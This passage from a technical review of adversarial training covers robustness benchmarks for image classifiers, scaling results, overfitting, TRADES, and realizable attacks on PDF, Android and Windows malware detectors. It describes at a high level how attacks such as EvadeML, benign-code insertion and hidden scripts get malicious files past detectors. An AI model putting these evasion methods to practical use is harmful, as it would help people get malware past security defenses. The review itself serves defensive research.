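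They also trained logistic regressions on artificial data and on the Iris collection of flower measurements. In both cases, gradient training on attacked examples quickly reached a margin of α, and training without attacks generally took much longer.

The exponential result assumes an unlucky choice of classifier in every round. A support vector machine that picks the separator with the largest margin would find the most robust classifier on the first fit, without any attacks. The result therefore shows that fitting all the stored attacks is not enough by itself, and that the number of rounds the defender needs can depend on which of the models that fit them the learning algorithm chooses. It does not show that retraining is slow in general.

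### Conflicts between batches

Discarding attacks may also cause problems within ordinary adversarial training, because each step uses only its own batch and can undo progress made on another. Xu and Li's group analyze this as a game whose players are the training examples, each aiming to lower the loss of its own batch. Gradient descent can lower the loss for all the examples in a batch together, since they share it, but examples in different batches may conflict.

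According to Xu and colleagues, the conflict arises when two examples with different labels have nearly identical representations in the network's inner layers. The network then gives both nearly the same probabilities, and raising the probability of one label tends to lower that of the other. They argue that such pairs are more common in adversarial training because an attack moves an image's internal representation toward that of another class. They conclude that training can cycle between batches without converging.

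This conclusion is too strong. Conflicting gradients are also common in ordinary training. If one batch has the loss (θ − 1)² and another has (θ + 1)², their gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between −1 and 1. Yet stochastic gradient descent with shrinking steps converges to θ = 0, which minimizes the combined loss. The analysis relies on a linear approximation over one small step. This can show that a step on one batch raises the loss on another, but not that training fails to converge.

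The proposed remedy, AT-Field, puts conflicting examples in the same update. For each attacked image, it finds the clean training image with the most similar representation and adds that image's loss, weighted by 0.1. To save time, it recomputes the clean images' representations only every 100 steps. Xu and colleagues added AT-Field to TDAT, a fast form of adversarial training that uses single-step attacks. The table gives the percentage of images a ResNet-18 labeled correctly, with robustness measured by AutoAttack.

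| Images | Training | Unaltered | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TDAT | 82.25 | 48.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | TDAT with AT-Field | 83.07 | 48.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | TDAT | 57.32 | 26.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | TDAT with AT-Field | 59.41 | 26.51 |

The gains are mostly in accuracy on unaltered images, and robustness barely changes. Adding clean images could explain part of this, but matching attacked images with random clean images or with the least similar ones brought performance back to about the level of the baseline methods. This suggests that how the images are matched matters. The matching adds 20% to 50% to the computation needed for training.

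In the same experiments, increasing the weight on clean images to 0.5 raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 87.84% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 40.54%. Keeping the clean data instead of replacing it therefore makes a large difference for networks too, even when every update continues from the current parameters.

### Where the equivalence holds

Tong's claim is correct about individual updates. Every run of Mądry's method is a form of retraining in which the defender adds a batch of attacks, trains on it for one step and then drops it. Most forms of retraining differ from Mądry's method because they keep old attacks, refit fully or train on clean data as well.

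Adversarial training and retraining need further conditions to agree on the final model. For a linear classifier with a convex loss, an exact attack and suitably shrinking steps, Mądry's method approaches the lowest robust loss. Retraining reaches the same loss if the defender keeps the attacks and minimizes the worst stored loss for each example. RAD's sum may lead to a different model, as it did when the attacker moved the points outward. These convergence arguments do not apply to deep networks, where the starting point can also change the result.

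The condition about stochastic gradient descent also excludes some models. Decision trees have no continuous parameters for it to update. Tong and colleagues chose iterative retraining for the support vector machines in their PDF study because it was the only defense that could be applied to every detector and attack they wanted to compare. They add that methods based on robust optimization might do better if someone developed them for these detectors. Their results therefore measure how well repeated refitting on stored attacks works, and a network trained with Mądry's single steps could do better or worse against the same attacker.

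## Measured robustness and its costs

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks against stronger attacks than they had used in training. The MNIST network, trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, correctly labeled 98.8% of unaltered test digits and 89.3% of digits altered by an attacker that took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. An ordinary network of the same design correctly labeled 99.2% of unaltered digits but only 6.4% after a single FGSM step.

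The CIFAR-10 network, trained with a limit of 8/255, correctly labeled 87.3% of unaltered photographs. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and to 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Accuracy was higher, at 64.2%, when the attacker had no access to the network and computed PGD examples on an independently trained copy. On MNIST, accuracy fell sharply soon after the attacker's limit passed the training limit of 0.3.

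### Network size

Mądry and colleagues also varied the size of their networks. On MNIST they started with two filters in the first convolutional layer, four in the second and 64 units in the next layer, then repeatedly doubled all three sizes. The small networks gave every digit the same label after training against PGD. A simple boundary can separate the training points and still cut through the balls around them, and a boundary that avoids every ball has to bend more. If a network is too small to represent such a boundary, giving every input the same label can have a lower robust loss than any useful classifier the network can represent.

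The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The table gives the percentage of test images each network labeled correctly.

| Network | Training | Unaltered | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7 | 0.8 |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2 | 3.5 |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4 | 43.7 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 |

Most of the robustness comes from the training method. Widening the PGD-trained network raised accuracy by only about two points under attack but by nearly eight on unaltered images. Much of the accuracy that the standard network lost on these images through PGD training was therefore due to its smaller size.

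### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, so researchers needed a common test. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The first two are versions of APGD. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other targets wrong labels with a loss that stays the same when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant, so overconfidence cannot make the gradient vanish. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack, without using gradients.

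Croce and colleagues report that in a large study, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original publications had reported for almost all defenses. In April 2026, RobustBench listed the original CIFAR-10 model at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two percentage points below the 2017 figure. Four defenses published in 2019 and 2020 scored between 0.00% and 1.35%, although they correctly label 89% to 94% of unaltered images.

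AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, raised one network's AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, the figure Bunzel gives for the most robust CIFAR-10 model. But an attack designed for MeanSparse, which replaces the operator's unhelpful gradient with a usable approximation, lowered the score to 73.10%. This is below the network's score without MeanSparse, so the operator seems to have hindered AutoAttack without making the network more robust. On a second network, MeanSparse raised the score from 71.07% to 72.08%, and the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%.

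### Synthetic images, larger models and more compute

The next table shows how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen at the 8/255 limit. The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate.

| Year | Network | Training | Unaltered | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
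| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | PGD, stopped early | 85.34 | 53.42 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million synthetic images | 95.76 | 74.97 |

Synthetic images made the largest difference. On RobustBench, the best model trained only on the 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images reaches 58.09%. The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The usual generator for CIFAR-10 was trained only on the same real images, so it adds variety but no new photographs.

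Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using generators of different quality. They then fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Better synthetic images lower both E and the term for data.

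The fit showed that earlier record holders had used networks too large for the amount of computation used to train them. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with about as much training computation as the 2023 model, which has 267 million parameters. Bartoldson's group then trained the 73.71% model with more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time.

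The 2025 result passed Bartoldson's by 1.3 points. Wu, Song and colleagues obtained it in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by training a larger model for longer. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs, where an epoch is nominally one pass through the training set. Enlarging the model raised this to 72.17%, and tripling the smaller model's training time raised it to 72.52%. The large model reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs.

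Transformers depend especially heavily on synthetic data. When Wu and colleagues trained the smaller model on real images alone, it labeled 56.9% of images correctly under a 40-step PGD attack and only 77.2% without an attack. With nine synthetic images for every real one, these figures rose to 73.8% and 94.4%. Leaving out the real images lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.2 percentage points.

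Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use the diffusion model's internal representations. During training, they add a term that pulls the classifier's representation of an attacked image toward the diffusion model's representation of the original. The diffusion model is not needed after training. With no synthetic images, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.27% to 57.71%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 84.62% to 89.18%. With 50 million synthetic images and the smaller transformer, robust accuracy rose by 0.7 points, to 72.03%. This is below Wu's record, which was set with a larger model and five times as many epochs.

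### ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and the customary l-infinity limit is 4/255. The best result appears to be from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% on unaltered images. The previous best under AutoAttack was 59.6%.

Wang and colleagues trained their model, which has about a billion parameters, on more than a billion web images. Because these images have captions instead of class labels, the model learned to match each attacked image to its caption. To reduce the computation, they trained first on shrunken images with a weak attack of one or two steps, then briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack. Training took about 12 times the computation of the previous best model. They estimate that using full-sized images and strong attacks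 throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

Smaller runs show that model size and data have to grow together. With the standard ImageNet training set, moving from their large model to a huge one raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.2 points. With a set of 13 million images and longer training, the same increase in size raised it by 2.2 points. Variety also helped by itself, since replacing the standard set with the larger one added 1.4 points without showing the model any more images in total.

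The billion-parameter model also labeled 70.4% of images correctly under l2 attacks with a limit of 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier l-infinity model, although it was trained only against l-infinity changes. Huang's 2026 method also helps on ImageNet, where it raised a mid-sized network trained with synthetic images from 54.34% to 56.42%, still far from the record.

### Images that no longer match their labels

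Bartoldson's group suspected that the predicted ceiling near 90% reflected a flaw in the test. They had three people and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled their best network. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object, and others clearly showed an object of a different class.

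If people labeled all the remaining test images correctly, their accuracy on the attacked test set would average 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. All three people were members of the research team, so the exact share of invalid images is uncertain.

This failure comes from the perturbation set in the min-max objective. When the true label changes within the ball, the objective penalizes a network for classifying the altered image correctly, and neither a better attack nor more training data can fix that. A perturbation set that excluded images whose true label has changed would fix it, but nobody can describe one with a simple norm.

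### Lower accuracy on unaltered images

Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. Under l-infinity limits, the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The average difference was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 for l2 changes of up to 0.5. These averages include old models, and Bunzel had to use a related architecture as the reference for about half of the models.

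Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this loss can be unavoidable. Balcan's artificial data follows their design. One feature matches the label 70% of the time, and many weak features together reveal the label almost perfectly, but the attacker can reverse the weak ones.

To be right nearly always on unaltered data, a classifier has to follow the weak features even when the reliable one disagrees. The attacker can then reverse the weak features and the classifier will follow them to the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the reliable feature is right with probability p, and the classifier's error on unaltered data is at most d, its robust accuracy is at most

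d · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.7 and an error of 1%, that is about 2.3%, compared with 70% for a classifier that uses only the reliable feature. This trade-off also comes from the objective, since even unlimited data and a perfect solver would not remove it.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be less severe for photographs. In Huang's comparison, a WideResNet-34-10 adversarially trained without synthetic images had an accuracy of 84.62% on unaltered images, while a similar network adversarially trained with 20 million synthetic images reached 92.44%. Robust accuracy also rose, from 55.27% to 67.31%. RobustBench lists 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images for a network of the second design trained without adversarial examples, so the gap shrinks from roughly ten points to a little over two. Much of the loss in early models therefore came from limited data rather than from the objective.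 The comparison somewhat favors adversarial training, because the ordinary network had no synthetic images to learn from.

### Setting the balance with TRADES

A defender can choose how much accuracy to give up. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimizes

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)),

where p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the labels, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one such list is from another. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalizes answers that change under attack, whether or not they were correct, and β sets its weight. Since δ does not appear in the first term, the attacker still maximizes the same objective that the defender minimizes.

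On RobustBench, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES scores 84.92% on unaltered images and 53.08% under AutoAttack. The same architecture trained with Mądry's method scores 87.14% and 44.04%. TRADES appears to add about nine points of accuracy under attack and lose about two on unaltered images, though part of the gain may come from when training stopped.

A larger β does not always make the network more robust. Wu and colleagues tried several values on their smaller transformer:

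| β | Unaltered | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2 | 71.2 |
| 3 | 94.4 | 71.3 |
| 4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 5 | 93.4 | 71.0 |
| 6 | 93.1 | 70.7 |

Both kinds of accuracy fall when β rises above 3. Earlier work had found 5 to be the best value for WideResNets, so a defender has to tune β for each architecture.

Another remedy is to combine two networks, one ordinary and one robust. MixedNUTS does this without further training and scores 95.19% on unaltered images and 69.71% under the strongest known attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary model, the smallest gap Bunzel found among CIFAR-10 models for l-infinity changes.

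### The price of the attack, and one-step training

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A one-step attack avoids most of this extra computation. Two fast methods use different safeguards. One starts FGSM from a random point in the perturbation ball, and the other penalizes networks whose gradient changes direction within the ball. On CIFAR-10, they score 43.21% and 43.93% on RobustBench with small networks, close to Mądry's 44.04%.

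One-step training can also fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples with a limit of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network still resisted FGSM. Pan saved the network every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches.

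Pan also compared the network just before and just after the collapse, 100 batches apart. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. The FGSM and PGD directions were closely aligned before the collapse, with a cosine of 0.82, and unrelated after it. FGSM had stopped finding harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on harmless inputs.

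During training, Pan kept a running average of the network's weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the training objective barely pushes the weights back toward the robust region. This is true of the loss under FGSM, but the min-max objective would rise steeply along the same line because it includes the perturbations that PGD finds. The collapse therefore results from the approximate solution of the inner problem.

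The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops too far below its best value. Pan combined this with a training loss that keeps the network's outputs on original and attacked images close together. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets. No runs with resets collapsed, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. On CIFAR-100, the method scored slightly higher than multi-step training with roughly half the computation. Resets do not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts along with the weights.

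Larger perturbations make collapse more likely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four one-step methods on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation limit of 12/255, two of them have 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other two have about 30% and 32%. One of the collapsed networks has the highest accuracy of the four on unaltered images, 80.23%, so a defender who checked only that figure would choose it.

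In Wang's ImageNet experiments, training with one-step attacks and then briefly with three-step attacks gave 52.5% accuracy under PGD, the same as using three-step attacks throughout, with half the computation. When the final stage also used one-step attacks, accuracy fell to 50.6%.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training overfits more gradually. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then declines. Meanwhile, robust loss on the training images keeps falling, and accuracy on unaltered test images stays stable or improves. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the attack used in training still works, but what the network learns from attacked training images no longer carries over to new ones.

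Their remedy is to stop training early. The defender sets aside some training images, attacks them after each epoch and keeps the version of the network that does best. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping gave Mądry's method about the same robustness as newer algorithms, including TRADES. RobustBench lists their early-stopped network at 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly above the TRADES network, which is half as wide.

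In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), Yifei Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to an imbalance between the attacker and the defender. While the step size is large, the defender cannot fit each attacked image closely. After the step size is cut, the defender can fit fine detail and starts to memorize features of the attacked training images that do not generalize to new images. The attack is no stronger than before, so it can no longer prevent this. They propose weakening the defender with regularization or strengthening the attack after the cut, and report that this prevents the decline even in very long runs.

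More data also reduces the decline. Huang and colleagues call training on images generated by diffusion models arguably the most effective remedy so far. Wu and colleagues trained on 50 million such images for as many as 10,000 epochs and kept the final network, without early stopping. This suggests that limited data is the main cause. The choice of loss may contribute, since Robey's BETA attack also reduced the decline.

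### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With very few training examples, adversarial training can produce a less accurate model than ordinary training, even under attack. Jacob Clarysse, Julia Hörrmann and Fanny Yang proved this for linear classifiers in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2023). They also observed it in image experiments with visible attacks that remove information about the class, such as masking part of the object.

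A simplified version of their setting shows the cause. One feature is 3 for positive examples and −3 for negative ones. Another 1,000 features are noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can change only the first feature, by up to 1. The classifier is the linear one with the widest margin on 40 training examples. With so many noise features, some combination of them separates the 40 examples by chance, and the classifier gives that combination some weight.

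In adversarial training, the attack shrinks the informative feature from 3 to 2 in every example. The noise then looks more useful by comparison, and the classifier relies on it more. Treating the noise in different examples as unrelated gives these approximate accuracies on new data:

| Training | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 88% |
| Adversarial | 88% | 79% |

With 160 examples, the accuracies under attack rise to about 99% for ordinary training and 95% for adversarial training. With unlimited data, both methods would ignore the noise and make no errors, since the attacker cannot push the first feature past zero. The min-max objective is therefore sound here, and training solves it exactly on the training examples. The errors with 40 examples occur because so small a sample represents the source too poorly.

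The result depends on the attack targeting the informative feature. If the attacker could also move the noise features, giving them less weight could reduce the adversarial training loss. CIFAR-10 is closer to this case, since l-infinity changes affect every pixel, and PGD training clearly helps there with 50,000 images. A defender with a small training set can check which case applies by also training an ordinary model and attacking both.

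## Whether small feature changes represent real attacks

The accuracies reported for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from attacks that change feature vectors directly. For a digital image this makes little difference, because an attacker can save the altered vector as a picture. An attacker trying to get a PDF file or an Android app past a detector has to change the file itself, and the detector then computes new features from it. Training against every change in a small ball protects such a detector only if the ball contains the feature changes that real attackers can produce.

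### Where the ball and the file disagree

Tong and colleagues describe mismatches in both directions. Some vectors in the ball match no working file. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so an attacker cannot add one and also lower the size without other edits. Other changes are easy to make but move the vector far outside the ball. For example, an attacker can fill a program with instructions that do nothing, which leaves the malicious behavior intact.

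An attack is *realizable* if it turns a real file e into another file e′ that the detector mislabels and that still does its malicious work. The feature-space model replaces the requirement about malicious behavior with a limit or penalty on the size of the change.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) lists four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the change automatically. The changed object must keep its function and look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code.

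Meeting these conditions usually alters more features than the attacker intended. A new function call, for instance, needs valid arguments and the components it depends on, and these may have features of their own. Pierazzi's group call the extra changes side-effect features. If x is the original vector, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the detector receives

φ(e′) = x + δ + η.

For software, the attacker generally cannot calculate η in advance, and it may make the file look either more or less suspicious.

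The group also prove two results about a set Ω of feature changes that reflects the requirements on real objects. A real attack can exist only if some change in Ω fools the classifier. The converse holds if the attacker can carry out every change in Ω on the real object, as with the pixels of a digital image. A classifier that no change in Ω can fool is therefore safe from real attacks, provided that Ω includes everything a real attacker can do.

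### Four PDF detectors and one real attack

Tong's group tested how much this matters for four PDF malware detectors, all support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel. SL2013 and Hidost both record structural paths, but Hidost merges similar ones and so has only 961 yes-or-no features. The two versions of PDFRate use 135 features of a file's content and metadata. PDFRate-R keeps their numerical values, while PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero.

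The main real attack was EvadeML, a search program that edits the objects in a working PDF. It uses the detector's score as a guide and runs each candidate in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records behavior, to confirm that the file is still malicious. The researchers hardened the detectors by retraining them iteratively, either on EvadeML's attacks on 40 of the malicious training files or on a feature-space attack, a coordinate-greedy search that penalizes the squared l2 length of the change.

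They then ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious files. The table gives the percentage of these files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector. The last column is for a feature-space attack that is not allowed to change certain essential features.

| Detector | Untreated | Feature-space retraining | Retraining on EvadeML | Feature-space retraining, essential features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
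| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 | 100 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 100 | 96 | Not tested |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | 100 | Not needed | 100 |

Feature-space retraining helped both structure-based detectors, but EvadeML still got about a third of the files past them. Retraining on EvadeML itself protected them much better. For PDFRate-R, retraining with the feature-space attack was good enough. When its 135 features were converted to binary values, the detector resisted EvadeML without any retraining, which surprised the researchers. The choice of features can evidently matter as much as the training method.

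Feature-space retraining also made the detectors less accurate on ordinary files. Their ROC AUC stayed at about 99% or higher, but they caught noticeably fewer malicious files at very low false-positive rates. For Hidost, the loss appeared at rates below 1%, the range in which a malware scanner has to work. Reducing the simulated attacker's penalty for changing features made SL2013 slightly more robust but further reduced its accuracy.

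### Conserved features

Tong and colleagues call the essential features in the last column *conserved features*. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. To find these features, they delete each object in a malicious PDF in turn and run the remaining file in the sandbox. If deletion stops the malicious behavior, they replace the object with one from a benign file and run the test again. The object's structural path counts as conserved for that file only if replacement also stops the malicious behavior.

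The lists differ from file to file, so the researchers merge them, dropping a feature if it was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was essential in. This leaves eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B.

Some of SL2013's eight conserved features concern JavaScript, but others, such as the path /Pages, are common in benign files too, so ordinary feature selection misses many of them. When Tong's group used an l1 penalty to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three were conserved. They had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones.

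During retraining, the simulated attacker now solves

minimize f(x) + λ · ‖x − xᴹ‖², subject to xᵢ = xᵢᴹ for every conserved feature i,

where f is the detector's score, xᴹ is the original malicious vector and λ sets the cost of changes. Everything else stays the same.

A simple case suggests why one constraint can have such a large effect. Suppose a malicious file and a benign file differ only in a feature that the malicious script needs. An unconstrained attacker deletes that feature, and retraining then adds the benign file's exact vector to the data with the label "malicious". The detector becomes less accurate on benign files and relies less on a feature that real attackers have to keep. Holding the feature fixed prevents both problems. The results fit this explanation, since the constraint made SL2013 and Hidost more robust and recovered much of the accuracy lost at low false-positive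 rates.

However, the outcome depends on exactly which features are on the list. The researchers also held fixed only the conserved features that mention JavaScript, as a human expert might. SL2013 and Hidost have the same four such features. With only these fixed, SL2013's robustness rose from 87% to 100%, while Hidost's fell from 100% to 53%. Tong and colleagues leave open how much small variations in the list matter.

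A detector that uses only conserved features is not a practical alternative. An SL2013 classifier limited to its eight conserved features stopped EvadeML every time, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files at a false-positive rate of 4%.

### Attacks that were not used in training

Tong's group next tested the hardened detectors against five other attacks. Two make a malicious file resemble benign ones, and one uses a neural network to choose which features to add. Another hides a malicious script inside a benign file. The last exploits a flaw in the program that computes PDFRate's features.

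Retraining on EvadeML often gave no protection against other attacks. The neural-network attack always evaded most of the detectors retrained this way, but it never evaded the three that the researchers had retrained in feature space with conserved features fixed. Under the attack on PDFRate's feature program, PDFRate-R was 30% robust after retraining on EvadeML and 100% robust after retraining in feature space. The same attack always evaded a detector built only on PDFRate-B's conserved features, but PDFRate-B retrained with those features fixed was still 98% robust, so retraining had evidently made it use other features as well.

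The hidden scripts were harder to stop. They sit in structural paths too rare for SL2013 and Hidost to record, so part of the evidence never reaches the classifier. Retraining with conserved features helped but did not fully solve the problem, and Tong and colleagues suspect that structure-based detectors may be inherently difficult to harden.

They conclude that training with the mathematical model generalizes better than training on one real attack. Two details weaken the comparison. They count the neural-network attack as realizable because it only adds features, but they ran it on vectors without building the files. Also, EvadeML is slow and attacked only 40 files for retraining, whereas the standard procedure attacks every malicious file in the training set. The feature-space detectors may have done better because they trained on more numerous and varied attacks.

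Later work on Android malware supports that explanation. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) trains detectors on the min-max objective, using only changes that keep the app working as perturbations. It compares two attacks that draw on the same set of changes. A greedy attack always picks the change that lowers the detector's score most. The other attack learns its strategy by trial and error, and the researchers add every successful evasion found during learning to the training data. The table gives the average percentage of malware that evaded seven detectors after 15 rounds of retraining.

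| Detectors trained on | Evasions by the greedy attack | Evasions by the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy attack | 35.6 | 62.4 |
| Learned attack | 16.3 | 9.9 |

Both rows come from realizable attacks, but only training on the learned one protected detectors well against an attack they had not seen, so realism by itself does not make training narrow. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because the greedy attack keeps reusing a small group of changes.

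Their detectors' robustness still depended on the kinds of change used in training. In another experiment, the defender trained with only half of the possible changes. The learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them. Routine updates also reduced robustness. When the researchers updated the hardened detectors each month on newly labeled apps, a fixed attacker's success rate averaged 19.4% over three years, compared with 0.1% without updates. Adding a round of fresh attacks to each update lowered the rate to 0.6%.

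### Norms and malware

A norm can also be a misleading measure of how hard an attack is. Pierazzi and colleagues tested Sec-SVM, a hardened version of a linear Android malware detector. Sec-SVM limits the size of each feature's weight, so an attacker must change more features to evade it. This is the right defense against an l1 attacker, who targets the largest weight.

The researchers inserted harmless code from benign apps into malicious ones. Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, forced them to add more features than the ordinary detector did, but every app that their editing software processed without an error evaded both. One piece of inserted code can add many features, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Hardening also reduced detection before any attack. The ordinary detector caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, and Sec-SVM caught 4,108.

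*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) compares PGD with an attack on working Windows programs. The detector turns each program into an image, so PGD can change every pixel slightly, whereas the real attack makes a few local changes to the code. The table gives the percentage of malware that evaded the detector and the percentage of unaltered malware it caught. The PGD limit is 8/255, and the PGD-trained model is the one that resisted PGD best.

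| Training | Evasions by PGD | Evasions by the real attack | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| PGD | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 |
| Real attack on recent malware | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| Real attack on recent and older malware | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

Five other PGD-trained models let through between 11.6% and 15.0% of the real attacks, so PGD training brought no consistent benefit. This evidence is limited because the real attack was weak to begin with and its success varied widely from month to month. Training on the real attack, however, clearly left the detector completely open to PGD. Li and his coauthors conclude that a model can only be called robust with respect to a particular threat.

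### Text, network traffic and Windows files

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked when unrealistic examples are good enough for training. These examples can be much faster to generate. For Windows malware, PGD, which produces unrealistic examples, took 0.002 seconds per example, while a realistic attack took 45 seconds.

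They studied three tasks. In text classification, the low-compute attack misspells words and the realistic one replaces them with synonyms. In detecting traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the low-compute attack is PGD, and the realistic one keeps related features consistent, for example by changing the number of bytes whenever it changes the number of packets. In Windows malware detection, the realistic attack edits working files. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

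| Task | No hardening | Trained on the cheap attack | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on adversarial examples that take little compute to generate partially protected text classifiers and fully protected botnet detectors, but did not protect malware detectors. The botnet detectors were protected even though none of the PGD examples satisfied the constraints of real traffic. Using four times as many examples did not change the malware result, and longer training on misspellings was never as effective as training on synonyms.

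To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the attacks changed the examples. In the botnet data, PGD and the realistic attack moved examples in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.88 to 0.97, and both attacks changed the same feature most on one botnet the researchers examined in detail. The cosines for text were about 0.9, but the misspelled examples were more tightly clustered and missed areas that the synonym examples reached. For malware, the cosine was only 0.39.

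PGD and the real attack also differed in how much they changed the malware. The researchers divided the length of each change by the distance from the original file to the nearest correctly labeled benign file. This ratio averaged about 0.02 for PGD and 42 for the real attack, though some extreme files probably raised the second average. When the ratio exceeds 1, a larger ε cannot solve the problem, because an l2 ball big enough to contain the real attack also contains the benign file's vector. The robust objective would then require the detector to call that benign file malicious.

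The researchers also trained on a feature-space attack that respected some of the rules of the Windows file format. This gave 75.8% accuracy, slightly worse than no hardening. The attack's changes were as small as PGD's and affected mainly one group of features, so it never came near the real attacks, and feature vectors that far away are of little use for training even if they are valid. This would explain the apparent conflict with Tong's results, where holding a handful of features fixed made a large difference.

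### Financial records

Financial tables have rules that are easier to write down. *FraudBench* (2026), a set of robustness tests for financial models, gives examples: a transaction amount must be positive, a customer can belong to only one category at a time, and some fields in a loan record must agree arithmetically. A change that breaks such a rule produces an invalid record, so it doesn't show that a fraudster could succeed.

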